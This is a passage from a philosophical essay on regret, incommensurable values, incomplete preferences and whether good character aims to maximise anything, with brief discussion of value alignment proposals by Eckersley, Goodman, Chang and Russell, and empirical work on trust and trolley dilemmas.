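Howard is more concerned with choices that change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. Some patients with recurrent lymphoma undergo chemotherapy so severe that they may spend a month in isolation. Beforehand, many see death as the only alternative and feel that they have no choice. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not consent to it again. A new patient can't use this to calculate how bad the treatment will be, because other people can't convey the experience. Comparing the percentages of patients who regret each option is more feasible, but a doctor or a judge could do that on the patient's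 behalf, and Howard thinks it leaves out the patient's own point of view. The patient can, however, learn that their priorities may change, and that palliative care, which they had hardly considered, is a real option. The patients who regretted the treatment need not have made a mistake, since nobody could have told them beforehand what they learned from it.

*Will I Regret This?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, is more sceptical. One of its examples is a doctor who refuses to sterilise a younger woman because she might regret it later. The article argues that regret does not itself harm us, is not a reliable sign that harm has occurred and does not prevent us from benefiting. The first claim conflicts with Schroeder's view that narrative regret can leave people unable to get on with their lives, and Schroeder's view is more plausible to anyone who has seen that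 happen. The point about reliability is stronger. An unreliable sign may be worth asking about, as with the car, but it is a poor reason to refuse an informed patient the sterilisation she has asked for.

### After killing one to save five

In *(How) Do you regret killing one to save five?*, Goldstein-Greenwood, Conway and colleagues (2020) studied regret in sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. They distinguished *affective regret*, which is feeling bad about a decision, from *cognitive regret*, which is thinking about how it might have gone differently. An earlier set of three studies, *The Regret Elements Scale*, had developed a questionnaire that measures the two separately, and linked affective regret to distress and cognitive regret to preparing for the future.

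In three of their four studies, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues had participants make their own decisions about the dilemmas. In the other, they randomly assigned participants to imagine having made one decision or the other, so the results can't be due simply to different kinds of people making different choices. People who chose to kill, or imagined having done so, felt much worse about their decision (affective regret) than people who refused. They were also somewhat less inclined to change it (cognitive regret), though the evidence for this was weaker and the difference did not always appear. Answering in public or in private made no difference.

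In these results, the choice that minimises regret may depend on what regret means. If regret is distress, people should on average refuse to kill the one. If it is the wish to have decided differently, weaker evidence suggests that they should kill. In the fourth study, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues also found tentative evidence that people who had chosen to kill felt less distress when they focused on what would have happened otherwise. If so, people could reduce their distress by changing what they think about, without having acted any differently.

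People may consider such feelings when they choose. In *Will I Regret It?*, Pletti, Lotto and colleagues (2016) asked participants to choose in similar dilemmas and rate the regret, guilt, shame, anger and disgust they would feel after each option. Participants generally expected stronger emotions after sacrificing someone than after letting several people die, though anger and regret did not always follow this pattern.

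But these findings don't show what people *ought* to regret. The dilemmas were hypothetical. More importantly, the distress of those who chose to kill has at least two explanations, which predict the same questionnaire answers. Williams could say that they chose rightly and were responding to a moral remainder, the claim of the person they had sacrificed. A deontologist could say that they chose wrongly and that their feelings were more accurate than their judgement.

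## Can everything that matters morally be put on one scale?

Lingering regret is a poor test of whether the things someone chose between lacked a common measure, though people sometimes use it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that someone who picks two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla. The vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate, but they could still compare the two.

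Philosophers who call values "incommensurable" may be making any of three claims:

- Values have no common unit. Oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast, though nobody can say how much better.
- Some pairs of options have no ranking. Neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good.
- Some trades are wrong even to contemplate. A decent person doesn't work out how much money they would want for a friend.

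Lacking a common unit of value is no great obstacle to an objective function, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can derive a unit from a ranking of gambles and certain outcomes. But the method assumes the ranking is complete, so options that can't be ranked are a more serious obstacle.

### A lawyer or a clarinettist

Suppose someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Neither career seems better overall. We might conclude that they are equally good, but there is an argument against this:

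1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

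Duncan Luce published a version of the small-improvement argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang gave the argument its name in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

Premise 2 is hard to deny if money matters at all, and premise 4 follows from what "equally good" means. Critics therefore focus on premises 1 and 3. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know which. If music is better by a wide margin, premise 1 is false, and premise 3 is true only because $1,000 is too little to close the gap. If the careers are equally good, premise 3 is false.

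Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case. You might taste coffee and jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original, but not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be ignorant of anything here, since you have tasted both drinks and nobody can judge better than you how they taste to you.

She also has an argument that doesn't rely on judging a particular pair. The legal career is worse than the musical one if the lawyer's salary is low enough, and better if it is high enough. Suppose a one-dollar raise can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then law would be worse with 50 cents less and better with 50 cents more, so a one-dollar raise would take it from worse to better.

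Someone who blames ignorance will reply that one particular dollar does make the difference, although nobody could say which. This is hard to believe about tea and coffee but easier to believe about careers, because people often misjudge how a life they have never lived would go.

### Is it only vagueness?

John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way as "bald". A man with a little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle it. In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome argues that this vagueness explains all the cases in which options seem to have no ranking. On his view, there are several acceptable ways to make "better career" precise. Law is better on some and music on others, and an extra $1,000 doesn't make law better on all of them. Premises 1 and 3 are then neither true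 nor false.

Broome used to argue that if the musical career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary gradually rises, there can't be a range of salaries at which neither career is better and they are definitely not equal. Since "better" is vague, the top of any such range must be blurred. At a salary in the blur, the musical career is definitely not better than the legal one, but it is unclear whether the legal one is better than the musical one. Broome thought this advantage was enough to make law definitely better. If so, no salary can be in the blur, and since the range would need a blurred top, there can be no range.

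Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle behind this argument. When choosing a holiday destination, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise he doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. Broome's principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France isn't large.

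Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He now puts more weight on the idea that the case for law grows steadily stronger as the salary rises. If "better" is vague, a higher salary makes law better on more of the possible ways of making the word precise. This growth is harder to explain if law is simply not better over a whole range of salaries.

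Chang replies to the appeal to vagueness that people can disagree about hard moral comparisons in a way they don't about borderline cases of a vague word. Suppose Jack and Jill each have to classify a borderline bald man as "bald" or "not bald". They could toss a coin, and if they chose differently, they wouldn't really be disagreeing. But if Jack says that keeping a certain promise would be morally better than bringing about some great happiness, and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can give reasons.

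The difference is real, but practical stakes might explain it. Chang grants that people would have something to argue about if taxes depended on who was bald. But she replies that whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo is worth arguing about even when the answer has no practical consequences. If she is right, anyone who treats such comparisons as vague has to describe a kind of vagueness that nobody may settle by tossing a coin.

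### Incomparable or on a par

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this is too quick, because "better", "worse" and "equally good" may not be the only ways for two things to compare. She proposes a fourth, which she calls being on a par.

Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, who is terrible, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before. Talentlessi is clearly worse than Mozart, so we can compare the two. Chang thinks one small change in a sculptor can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the line to Michelangelo.

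This resembles the argument that a man with a full head of hair must be bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument about comparability works only because "comparable" is vague. Chang denies that it is vague, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable, but Elson thinks this defence fails.

Chang also admits an exception. If nobody can weigh one person's welfare against another's, as in one of the theories Brown discussed, an outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second outcome better, so a small change can make incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases in which we can balance one consideration against another. But she and Raz disagree partly about whether we can balance music against money.

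For anyone trying to write an objective function, these disputes matter less than they seem to. If Raz or Chang is right, no complete ranking of careers is correct. If Broome is right, there are several acceptable rankings and no fact about which to use. There might be one correct ranking only if the problem is that we don't know how the careers compare, and in that case nobody knows what the ranking is.

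### More than one function

Suppose someone judges that neither a legal career nor a musical one is better than the other, and that this would still be true if the legal career paid somewhat more, although the higher pay would make it a better legal career. A single utility function can't represent these judgements. It would have to assign the musical career the same number as each version of the legal career, so both versions would have the same number even though one is better.

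We can represent these judgements with a set of functions. As Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), if we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms for expected utility, we get a set of expected utility functions instead of one. One option ranks above another if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Suppose the set contains one function that emphasises pay, one that emphasises the work itself, and every mixture of the two:

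| Career | Emphasis on pay | Emphasis on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 70 | 40 |
| Lawyer with $1,000 more | 71 | 41 |
| Clarinettist | 50 | 60 |
| Music teacher | 55 | 45 |

The better-paid legal career scores higher than the other on both functions, so a person who could have either should not choose the worse-paid one. Neither legal career scores higher than playing the clarinet on both functions, or lower on both. A single function couldn't represent this pattern.

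If we rule out an option only when a single other option ranks above it on every function, the person may also teach music. Teaching pays better than the clarinet, and the work is better than in either legal career. The rule therefore permits teaching even though it doesn't come first on either function, or on any mixture of the two. A stricter rule would permit only options that come first on at least one function.

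Teaching looks even worse when gambles are considered. A coin toss between the original legal career and the clarinet averages 60 on pay and 50 on the work, which beats teaching on both. So the toss ranks above teaching, although neither of its results does. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, they can't satisfy independence without sometimes favouring a gamble like this one, none of whose results is preferable to any result of the alternative. The paper suggests giving up independence.

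Whether to give it up may depend on why the ranking has gaps. If there is a correct way to weigh pay against work but the person doesn't know it, the toss is clearly a better bet than teaching, because its average is higher whichever weighting is correct. If there is no correct weighting, it is much less obvious why someone should prefer a toss between two careers when neither is better than teaching, which they could have for certain.

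### Worse off by permissible steps

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who deny that rationality requires a complete ranking. But Broome illustrates a possible drawback of incomplete preferences with a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. In occupied France, the student had to choose between staying with his mother, who needed him, and joining the Free French Forces in Britain.

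In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route on the first day, but he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by the only one left, which is more dangerous. If staying is incomparable with leaving by either route, each choice seems permissible on its own. Yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one, which was definitely better.

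In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse than another available plan. Wentworth had earlier thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. He imagined an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other.

The student differs from Mr S., whose circular preferences about jobs exposed him to a money pump. Mr S. preferred each swap to keeping what he had, whereas the student had no preference between staying and leaving. The student can therefore avoid the loss without acting against any preference, by following a policy of never ending up with something worse than what he has turned down. Once he has refused the safer route, the policy rules out the dangerous one, so he stays with his mother.

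*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a rule of this kind works under fairly general conditions. At each point the agent looks ahead, considers the plans its own preferences allow, and avoids any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. If its preferences are stable and not circular, it never accepts a sure loss, even when chance affects the outcome. The article is a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, who had criticised a proposal to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to shut down.

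A critic might say that the policy fills the gaps in the student's preferences, because after the first day he behaves exactly as if he preferred staying to the dangerous route. The article answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay at the outset, since it could just as well have gone to the water.

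It is less clear that the student *must* follow the policy. On the second day he might ask why an option he no longer has should affect what he does now. Broome has suggested that leaving may not be irrational if the student reconsiders and disowns his earlier decision. Chang thinks the student could give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother on the first day. But as Broome points out, he may choose without making that commitment.

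Still, the policy is available, which weakens Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness. If a person can always avoid the loss without acting against their preferences, it is hard to blame the loss on gaps in those preferences.

### A month away from a spouse

Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant. Raz thinks refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Someone who does put them on one scale may live well in many ways, but isn't capable of that kind of companionship. Raz rejects the explanation that indignant people value companionship more than any amount of money, because it implies that people who give up companionship for money are acting against reason.

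Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage. We could also represent Raz's view as a ranking, with refusing at once above refusing after working out a price, and both above accepting. A function could then match every verdict that a loyal spouse would give. But a person who consults the function to find out whether the offer is high enough has already done what their spouse would resent. So Raz's example counts against the guidance claim more than the representation claim.

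The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a broader argument. On her view, something is good, roughly speaking, if it is rational to value it, and there are different ways of valuing things. We might admire a painting, love a parent and be loyal to a friend. These attitudes differ in kind as well as in strength, and a number can record only the strength. Anderson also thinks that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if making it would serve no practical purpose. She gives three kinds of case:

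- Ranking all works of art by their intrinsic merit would be boring and foolish.
- On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim.
- If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you should think about what you owe each of them, not about which is worth more.

Chang replies that we do sometimes need such comparisons. A curator who can carry only one painting out of a burning museum can't dismiss the question of which is better. She thinks that few choices resemble the free Sunday and that two things can be comparable without sharing some single valuable property.

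Chang is probably right that Anderson hasn't shown that these goods have no ranking. Someone who considers what they owe their mother and their friend may well conclude that they ought to save their mother. A function can record that conclusion, but it would leave out how they reached it. If Anderson is right, they ought to save their mother because of what a child owes a parent, not because one number is higher than another, so Anderson's argument is a better objection to the explanation claim.

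### Adding people to the world

Some of the hardest comparisons are between outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. An argument by Derek Parfit leads by small, plausible steps to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the view that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned arguments like this into theorems. To see how one of them works, suppose we want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. We judge that a million people with a welfare of 100 each are at least as good as any number of people with a welfare of 3 or less. Now consider three changes:

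1. We raise the million people to 101 and add 100 million people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this doesn't make things worse.
2. We give all 101 million people a welfare of 2 instead. This removes the inequality and slightly raises the total, from 201 million to 202 million, so the result is at least as good.
3. We raise all of them to 3, which is better for everyone.

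In a complete and transitive ranking, the final population must be better than the original million. But we began by judging the original million at least as good as any such population, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four judgements.

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang proposes a way to block arguments of this type. If two neighbouring populations in Parfit's series are on a par, we can't infer that the last population is better than the first. This works only if the two neighbours remain on a par however many people we add to the larger one. Chang concedes that parity doesn't usually last like that, since a big enough pay rise can make one of two careers that were on a par better than the other, but she thinks it might in this case.

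In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that machines and rigid bureaucracies should not use a single objective function to make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, because any such function must violate some strong moral intuition. He proposes that they use a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unordered, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

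Eckersley proves that at least two of the four comparisons above must be missing. If only one were missing, transitivity would fill it in from the other three, and the result would contradict the fourth judgement. There is a similar result for probabilities. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgement has a 25% chance or more of being violated. In a longer circle, that minimum is one divided by the number of judgements.

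But the theorems don't show that there is no correct ranking. One of the four judgements may be false, and Michael Huemer has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a powerful system while people are so uncertain and divided. This is a good reason not to write down a single function now. It bears on the specification claim, but the representation claim could still be true.

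### Can a machine make a hard choice?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's idea of parity to argue that some choices are beyond any system that maximises a number. He argues against the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis", according to which we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Goodman argues that no such signal can represent how two options compare if they are on a par.

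Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while others think the rules are unfair if they leave one group with less. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three mathematical conditions inspired by such ideas are, in general, incompatible. Goodman concludes that competing definitions of fairness are on a par, and that people have to commit themselves to one before a machine can apply it. But the proof doesn't establish that the definitions are on a par, because two definitions can conflict even if one of them is better.

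Chang is more hopeful about machines. *Human in the Loop!* proposes designing them to recognise hard choices, as a new way of involving people in the machines' decisions. Chang distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. In those cases, she thinks it is always permissible to toss a coin, at least as far as the merits of the options go. When options are on a par, she thinks the way they compare never permits this. That is plausible for having children or choosing a career, but less plausible for coffee and tea, which also seemed to be neither equal nor ranked. Chang could say that tossing a coin between coffee and tea is fine because it saves time, but it would seem fine even to someone with plenty of time to decide.

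A natural reply to Goodman is that a machine could be uncertain about the objective. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has proposed machines that begin unsure of what people value and learn it from their choices. Whether this is enough depends on what the machine does with its uncertainty. Suppose it gives equal probability to the two functions in the table of careers and averages them into a single function. The lawyer and the clarinettist then both score 55, and an extra $1,000 lifts the lawyer to 56. The machine would recommend law because of a small pay rise, which contradicts premise 3 of the small-improvement argument.

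The machine could instead keep the functions separate, reject only options that do worse on all of them, and ask the person to choose among the rest. Eckersley similarly suggests acting on the option most likely to be best only if it is ahead by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Such a machine could respect hard choices without a theory of parity.

Goodman also objects that there may be nothing for the machine to learn until the person has chosen. If someone settles on the clarinet by committing to it, they didn't already prefer it. A machine that inferred a long-standing preference from the choice would be wrong about what they preferred the day before, though it might still predict quite well what they would say to a law firm the day after.

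## Does a person of good character aim to maximise anything?

The guidance claim is that a good person deliberates by an objective function, or is moved by it. Its critics have mostly argued by describing commitments to a marriage, a career or a cause, and asking what would be left of them if the claim were true. Someone who has made such a commitment doesn't keep checking whether something else would do more good.

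### George and Jim

Bernard Williams published the two most famous cases in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In the first, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

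Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of the villagers if Jim shoots one himself. If he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought it was wrong about George but probably right about Jim, so his objection can't be that the verdicts are mistaken. He objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious, and to the way they reach them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

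1. For a utilitarian, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.
2. So what George ought to do depends on everybody else's plans, including those of the chemist who would take the job instead.
3. George's opposition to the weapons enters the calculation only as one source of satisfaction or distress among many. He must set it aside whenever other people's plans tip the balance.
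4. Someone who was ready to do this with every conviction would not be acting from convictions of their own.
5. So nobody can be guided by utilitarianism and keep their integrity.

"Integrity" here doesn't mean honesty. It means that a person's actions come from the commitments around which they have built their life.

Williams argued that a person who settled every question by weighing goods would have no integrity to weigh. A utilitarian might reply that George's integrity matters less than preventing the weapons the zealous chemist might help to make, but this reply still treats integrity as one more good to weigh.

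A better reply is that doing the most good can itself be a commitment. Someone who repeatedly gives up comfortable jobs to help the poor clearly has convictions. Williams answered that this commitment depends on people having other projects for it to promote. If everyone in a village wanted only that their neighbours should get what they wanted, nobody would want anything in particular. This argument rules out everybody caring only about the total good, but it doesn't rule out George doing so, because his neighbours have plenty of ordinary wants.

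Step 4 also needs qualifying. If Jim should probably shoot, people must sometimes act against their deepest commitments, and a commitment can be real even if someone would break it to save nineteen lives. The objection is strongest against someone who abandons their commitments whenever doing so would make the total even slightly higher. Such a person might also be puzzled by the agent-regret Jim would feel after shooting, since in their view he has simply saved nineteen people.

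### The wife and the hospital visitor

In 1976 Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams said that he has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that her being his wife would be reason enough.

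Michael Stocker gave a similar case in the same year. You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him for being such a good friend and for travelling all the way across town. Smith says he is only doing what he thinks is his duty, or what will be best. At first you take this for modesty, but it is literally true. He came because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, or would be easier to cheer up.

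Smith has done nothing wrong, and his visits did you good until he explained them. But you valued them as visits from a friend, and Smith's reason for coming had nothing to do with you in particular. Stocker concluded that people who act on the reasons given by modern ethical theories will miss out on love and friendship, and that those who do act from love and friendship will have motives their theory doesn't endorse.

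Both cases also apply to people who aren't maximisers. A Kantian who visits out of duty disappoints the patient just as much, and a deontologist can also stop to check whether saving his wife is permissible. But Julia Driver (2001), in an *Introduction* to a set of essays on character, describes a further problem for consequentialists. If things have value to the extent that they promote overall well-being, a consequentialist seems bound to see a friend as a means to overall well-being.

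### Juan and Linda

Peter Railton's 1984 reply to these objections depends on separating the moment when someone acts from a later occasion when he reflects. A man can save his wife without a second thought and still ask himself, years later, whether he ought to care about her so much more than about strangers.

Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities, and they normally meet every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. The fare would have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose the well would do more good, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and goes anyway.

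By Railton's standard, Juan has acted wrongly, but he may still have the character he ought to have. Suppose he makes five extra trips a year, and each does 10 units less good than the donation would, a loss of 50 units. A less devoted Juan would send the money to Oxfam every time, but he would also become more cynical and self-centred, and do 80 units less good elsewhere in his life that year. The devoted Juan therefore does 30 units more good over the year, although he acts wrongly five times. He can't do the extra 50 units of good by keeping his devotion and overruling it whenever the donation would do more good, because a man who could do that would already be the less devoted Juan.

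Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. The idea relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, and adds a claim about the person's character. Juan goes to see Linda because he loves her, without thinking about overall well-being, but he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who wins more matches by concentrating on the game rather than on winning. The player still wants to win, and would try another approach if this one stopped working.

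Juan's motive is the one Linda would hope for, and few of us would admire a husband who would stay devoted whatever it did to other people, so many people's first reaction is that she should be satisfied with this. But suppose a new drilling method makes wells much cheaper, so that each extra trip now does 40 units less good than the donation. Juan's devotion then loses 200 units of good a year and still preserves only 80, so he should now try to love Linda less, although nothing about her or their marriage has changed.

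Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley pressed this kind of objection in 1995. They accepted that friendship has conditions, since I might drop a friend who turned out to be cruel or betrayed me. But those conditions are about the friend or the friendship, whereas Juan's condition is about the total amount of good in the world. Elinor Mason replied that a sophisticated consequentialist would assess only the general disposition to have friends, not each friend. This makes it less likely that Juan will ever have to give Linda up, but the price of wells could still decide whether he does.

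Things outside a relationship can sometimes count against it. Sartre's student, for example, had reason to consider leaving his mother to fight the Nazis, even if she had done nothing to deserve it. The problem with Juan's condition seems to be that such a small difference can trigger it. If his devotion came out one unit behind instead of 30 ahead, he would already have reason to start loving Linda less. He could avoid this by requiring only that his way of life be decent and do a fair amount of good. A good person could plausibly accept that condition, but would then no longer be trying to live the life that does the *most* good.

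### Traits that do good

Consequentialists can also define the virtues by their effects. In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver holds that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, and that having one requires no theory or special insight. She thinks modest people underestimate their own worth a little, and that this is a virtue because it prevents much envy and rivalry. They can't be underestimating themselves in order to prevent these, since they don't know they are doing it.

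Copp and Sobel (2004) point out in *Morality and Virtue* that the traits that count as virtues on an account like Driver's could be surprising. If vain surgeons took more care than humble ones, and the benefit outweighed the harm their vanity did, vanity would be a virtue in surgeons. Copp and Sobel contrast this approach with Rosalind Hursthouse's, on which honesty, for example, includes telling the truth for the right reasons, noticing when honesty is at issue, and being pleased when it wins out. Driver can also value these things, but only if they do some good.

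Defining the virtues by their effects leaves open what makes an act right. Suppose a father crawling from a crashed plane can save either his son or a scientist who is about to discover a cure for cancer. According to Driver, consequentialists can say two things about him:

- An act is right if it comes from a virtue, and parental love is a virtue because of its good effects. So the father is right to save his son. But it is then harder to make sense of the thought that someone did the wrong thing out of a generous nature, or the right thing only because they were ruthless.
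- An act is right if it has the best results. So saving his son is wrong, but we should praise the father for it, because it shows a trait that usually does good.

David Brink objects that the father has a *duty* to save his son. Driver suggests that Brink could press the point by imagining that a world of devoted parents contained no more good than a world of impartial ones, and asking whether it wouldn't still be good for parents to care specially about their own children. Driver thinks consequentialists can meet some of these worries, but calls this a tough challenge.

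Dale Jamieson argued in 2007 that utilitarians should sometimes be virtue theorists, and his main example was climate change. A commuter who works out each morning whether driving will make the climate worse will find that one journey makes almost no difference and that other people will drive regardless. So the commuter drives, as does everybody else who makes the same calculation. People also tend to fudge such calculations in their own favour. Jamieson concluded that utilitarians should want people to have traits such as temperance and humility, which lead them to live differently without calculating what others will do.

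A single temperate person can make a difference even if a single journey doesn't, partly because a trait affects thousands of choices and other people may copy it. Jamieson's argument depends only on the claim that a population of calculators would do worse than a population of temperate people, so not every temperate person has to accept this explanation. If that claim is true, utilitarians have a reason of their own to hope that the guidance claim is false.

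### One lie for five honest people

Perhaps the mistake was to choose happiness as the objective. A person of good character might be trying to maximise virtue itself.

Suppose five of Nadia's colleagues regularly cheat on their expenses. She could tell them a moving but invented story about a friend ruined by a false expense claim. They would believe it, come to hate cheating, and be honest for the rest of their lives. If Nadia wants to maximise honesty, she should lie. Yet we normally expect an honest person to refuse.

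Philip Pettit distinguishes *promoting* a value from *honouring* it. Promoting honesty means bringing about as much of it as possible, no matter whose it is. Honouring honesty means being honest oneself, even if there is less honesty in the world as a result. Pettit, a consequentialist, thinks promoting is the right response to every value. His opponents think we should honour at least some values. On their view, a person can wish her colleagues were honest and do a lot to encourage them, but she may not lie to them, even to make them more honest.

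Nadia might instead maximise her *own* honesty. A function that gave extra weight to her honesty at the time of the choice, as Abe's ranking did with his promises, could match all of an honest person's verdicts.

As a guide, though, the aim of maximising her own virtue would make Nadia worse. She would refuse to deceive her colleagues because of what it would do to her character, when an honest person would be thinking about the colleagues and what is true. Utilitarians accuse people who refuse to do something terrible for the greater good of moral self-indulgence, meaning that they care more about their own innocence than about the people they could have saved. Williams replied in an essay that refusing isn't enough to make someone self-indulgent. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot because of the man in front of him, he is concerned about that man. He is self-indulgent if he is moved by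 an image of himself as someone who doesn't shoot people. An instruction to maximise one's own virtue would encourage the second kind of motive.

Thomas Hurka's theory suggests another reason not to make virtue the objective. As Copp and Sobel explain it, Hurka starts with basic goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and counts loving these things for themselves as a further good. A virtue is a good attitude of this kind, but loving a good is always worth less than the good itself. A compassionate nurse hates her patients' pain. If she delayed their morphine so that she could go on being compassionate, she would be neglecting the purpose of her compassion, which is to relieve that pain.

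People can still work on their characters. Benjamin Franklin kept a chart of thirteen virtues and marked his failings on it every day. But someone who does this to treat other people better can stop using the chart once it has helped them do so.

### Whom do people trust?

If good people don't calculate, we might expect others to be wary of those who do. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested a similar idea in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. They told American volunteers how another person had answered a moral dilemma, and why. In the main case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. One person approved of pushing him because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other disapproved because killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

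The volunteers then played a trust game. Each had a small sum and could send any part of it to the other person. The experimenters would multiply whatever they sent, and the other person could return as much or as little as they liked. So it made sense to send a lot only to someone trustworthy. These are the average shares that volunteers sent in four of the dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Sent to a person who rejected the killing | Sent to a person who approved of it |
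|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger off the footbridge | 63% | 40% |
| Drop the stranger through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker | 53% | 59% |
| Stab a trapped soldier who begs his leader not to leave him to be tortured | 51% | 64% |

The first row comes from a hypothetical game with 219 volunteers, 80% of whom said they would rather play with the person who rejected pushing. In a real-money version, 144 volunteers each played with only one of the two people, and the shares were 59% and 40%. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

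These results don't show that people distrust calculation as such. Sacrificing one life to save five is the same sum on the footbridge and at the switch, but it reduced trust only on the footbridge. Everett and his colleagues think the difference is that pushing the stranger uses him as a mere means. In a later version of the soldier's dilemma, with 454 volunteers, some read that the soldier wanted to die and others that he didn't. When the other person's answer respected the soldier's wishes, their reason made no detectable difference, whether it was to reduce suffering, to respect what the soldier wanted or never to kill. Stocker's patient cared very much about Smith's reasons, but the patient was hoping for a friend, while the volunteers were only concerned with getting their money back.

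Later work supports the original result for the footbridge but disputes the explanation. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) found that people mostly trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants read versions of a dilemma about a doctor who can save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with one soldier in it. On a five-point scale, participants who approved of this trusted others who approved about 1.2 points more than others who didn't. Participants who disapproved trusted fellow disapprovers about 0.8 points more. Most participants approved, so overall the utilitarians were trusted more.

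Everett and his colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because volunteers who would have pushed the stranger did not consistently prefer others who would. But Bostyn and his colleagues found the same pattern of agreement in their pilot study of the footbridge and in later experiments by Everett's group. The explanation also fits the table, since in each row the larger share went to the person who gave the more popular answer. The safest conclusion is that agreement matters a great deal, and that the kind of sacrifice matters too, partly because it affects how many people agree.

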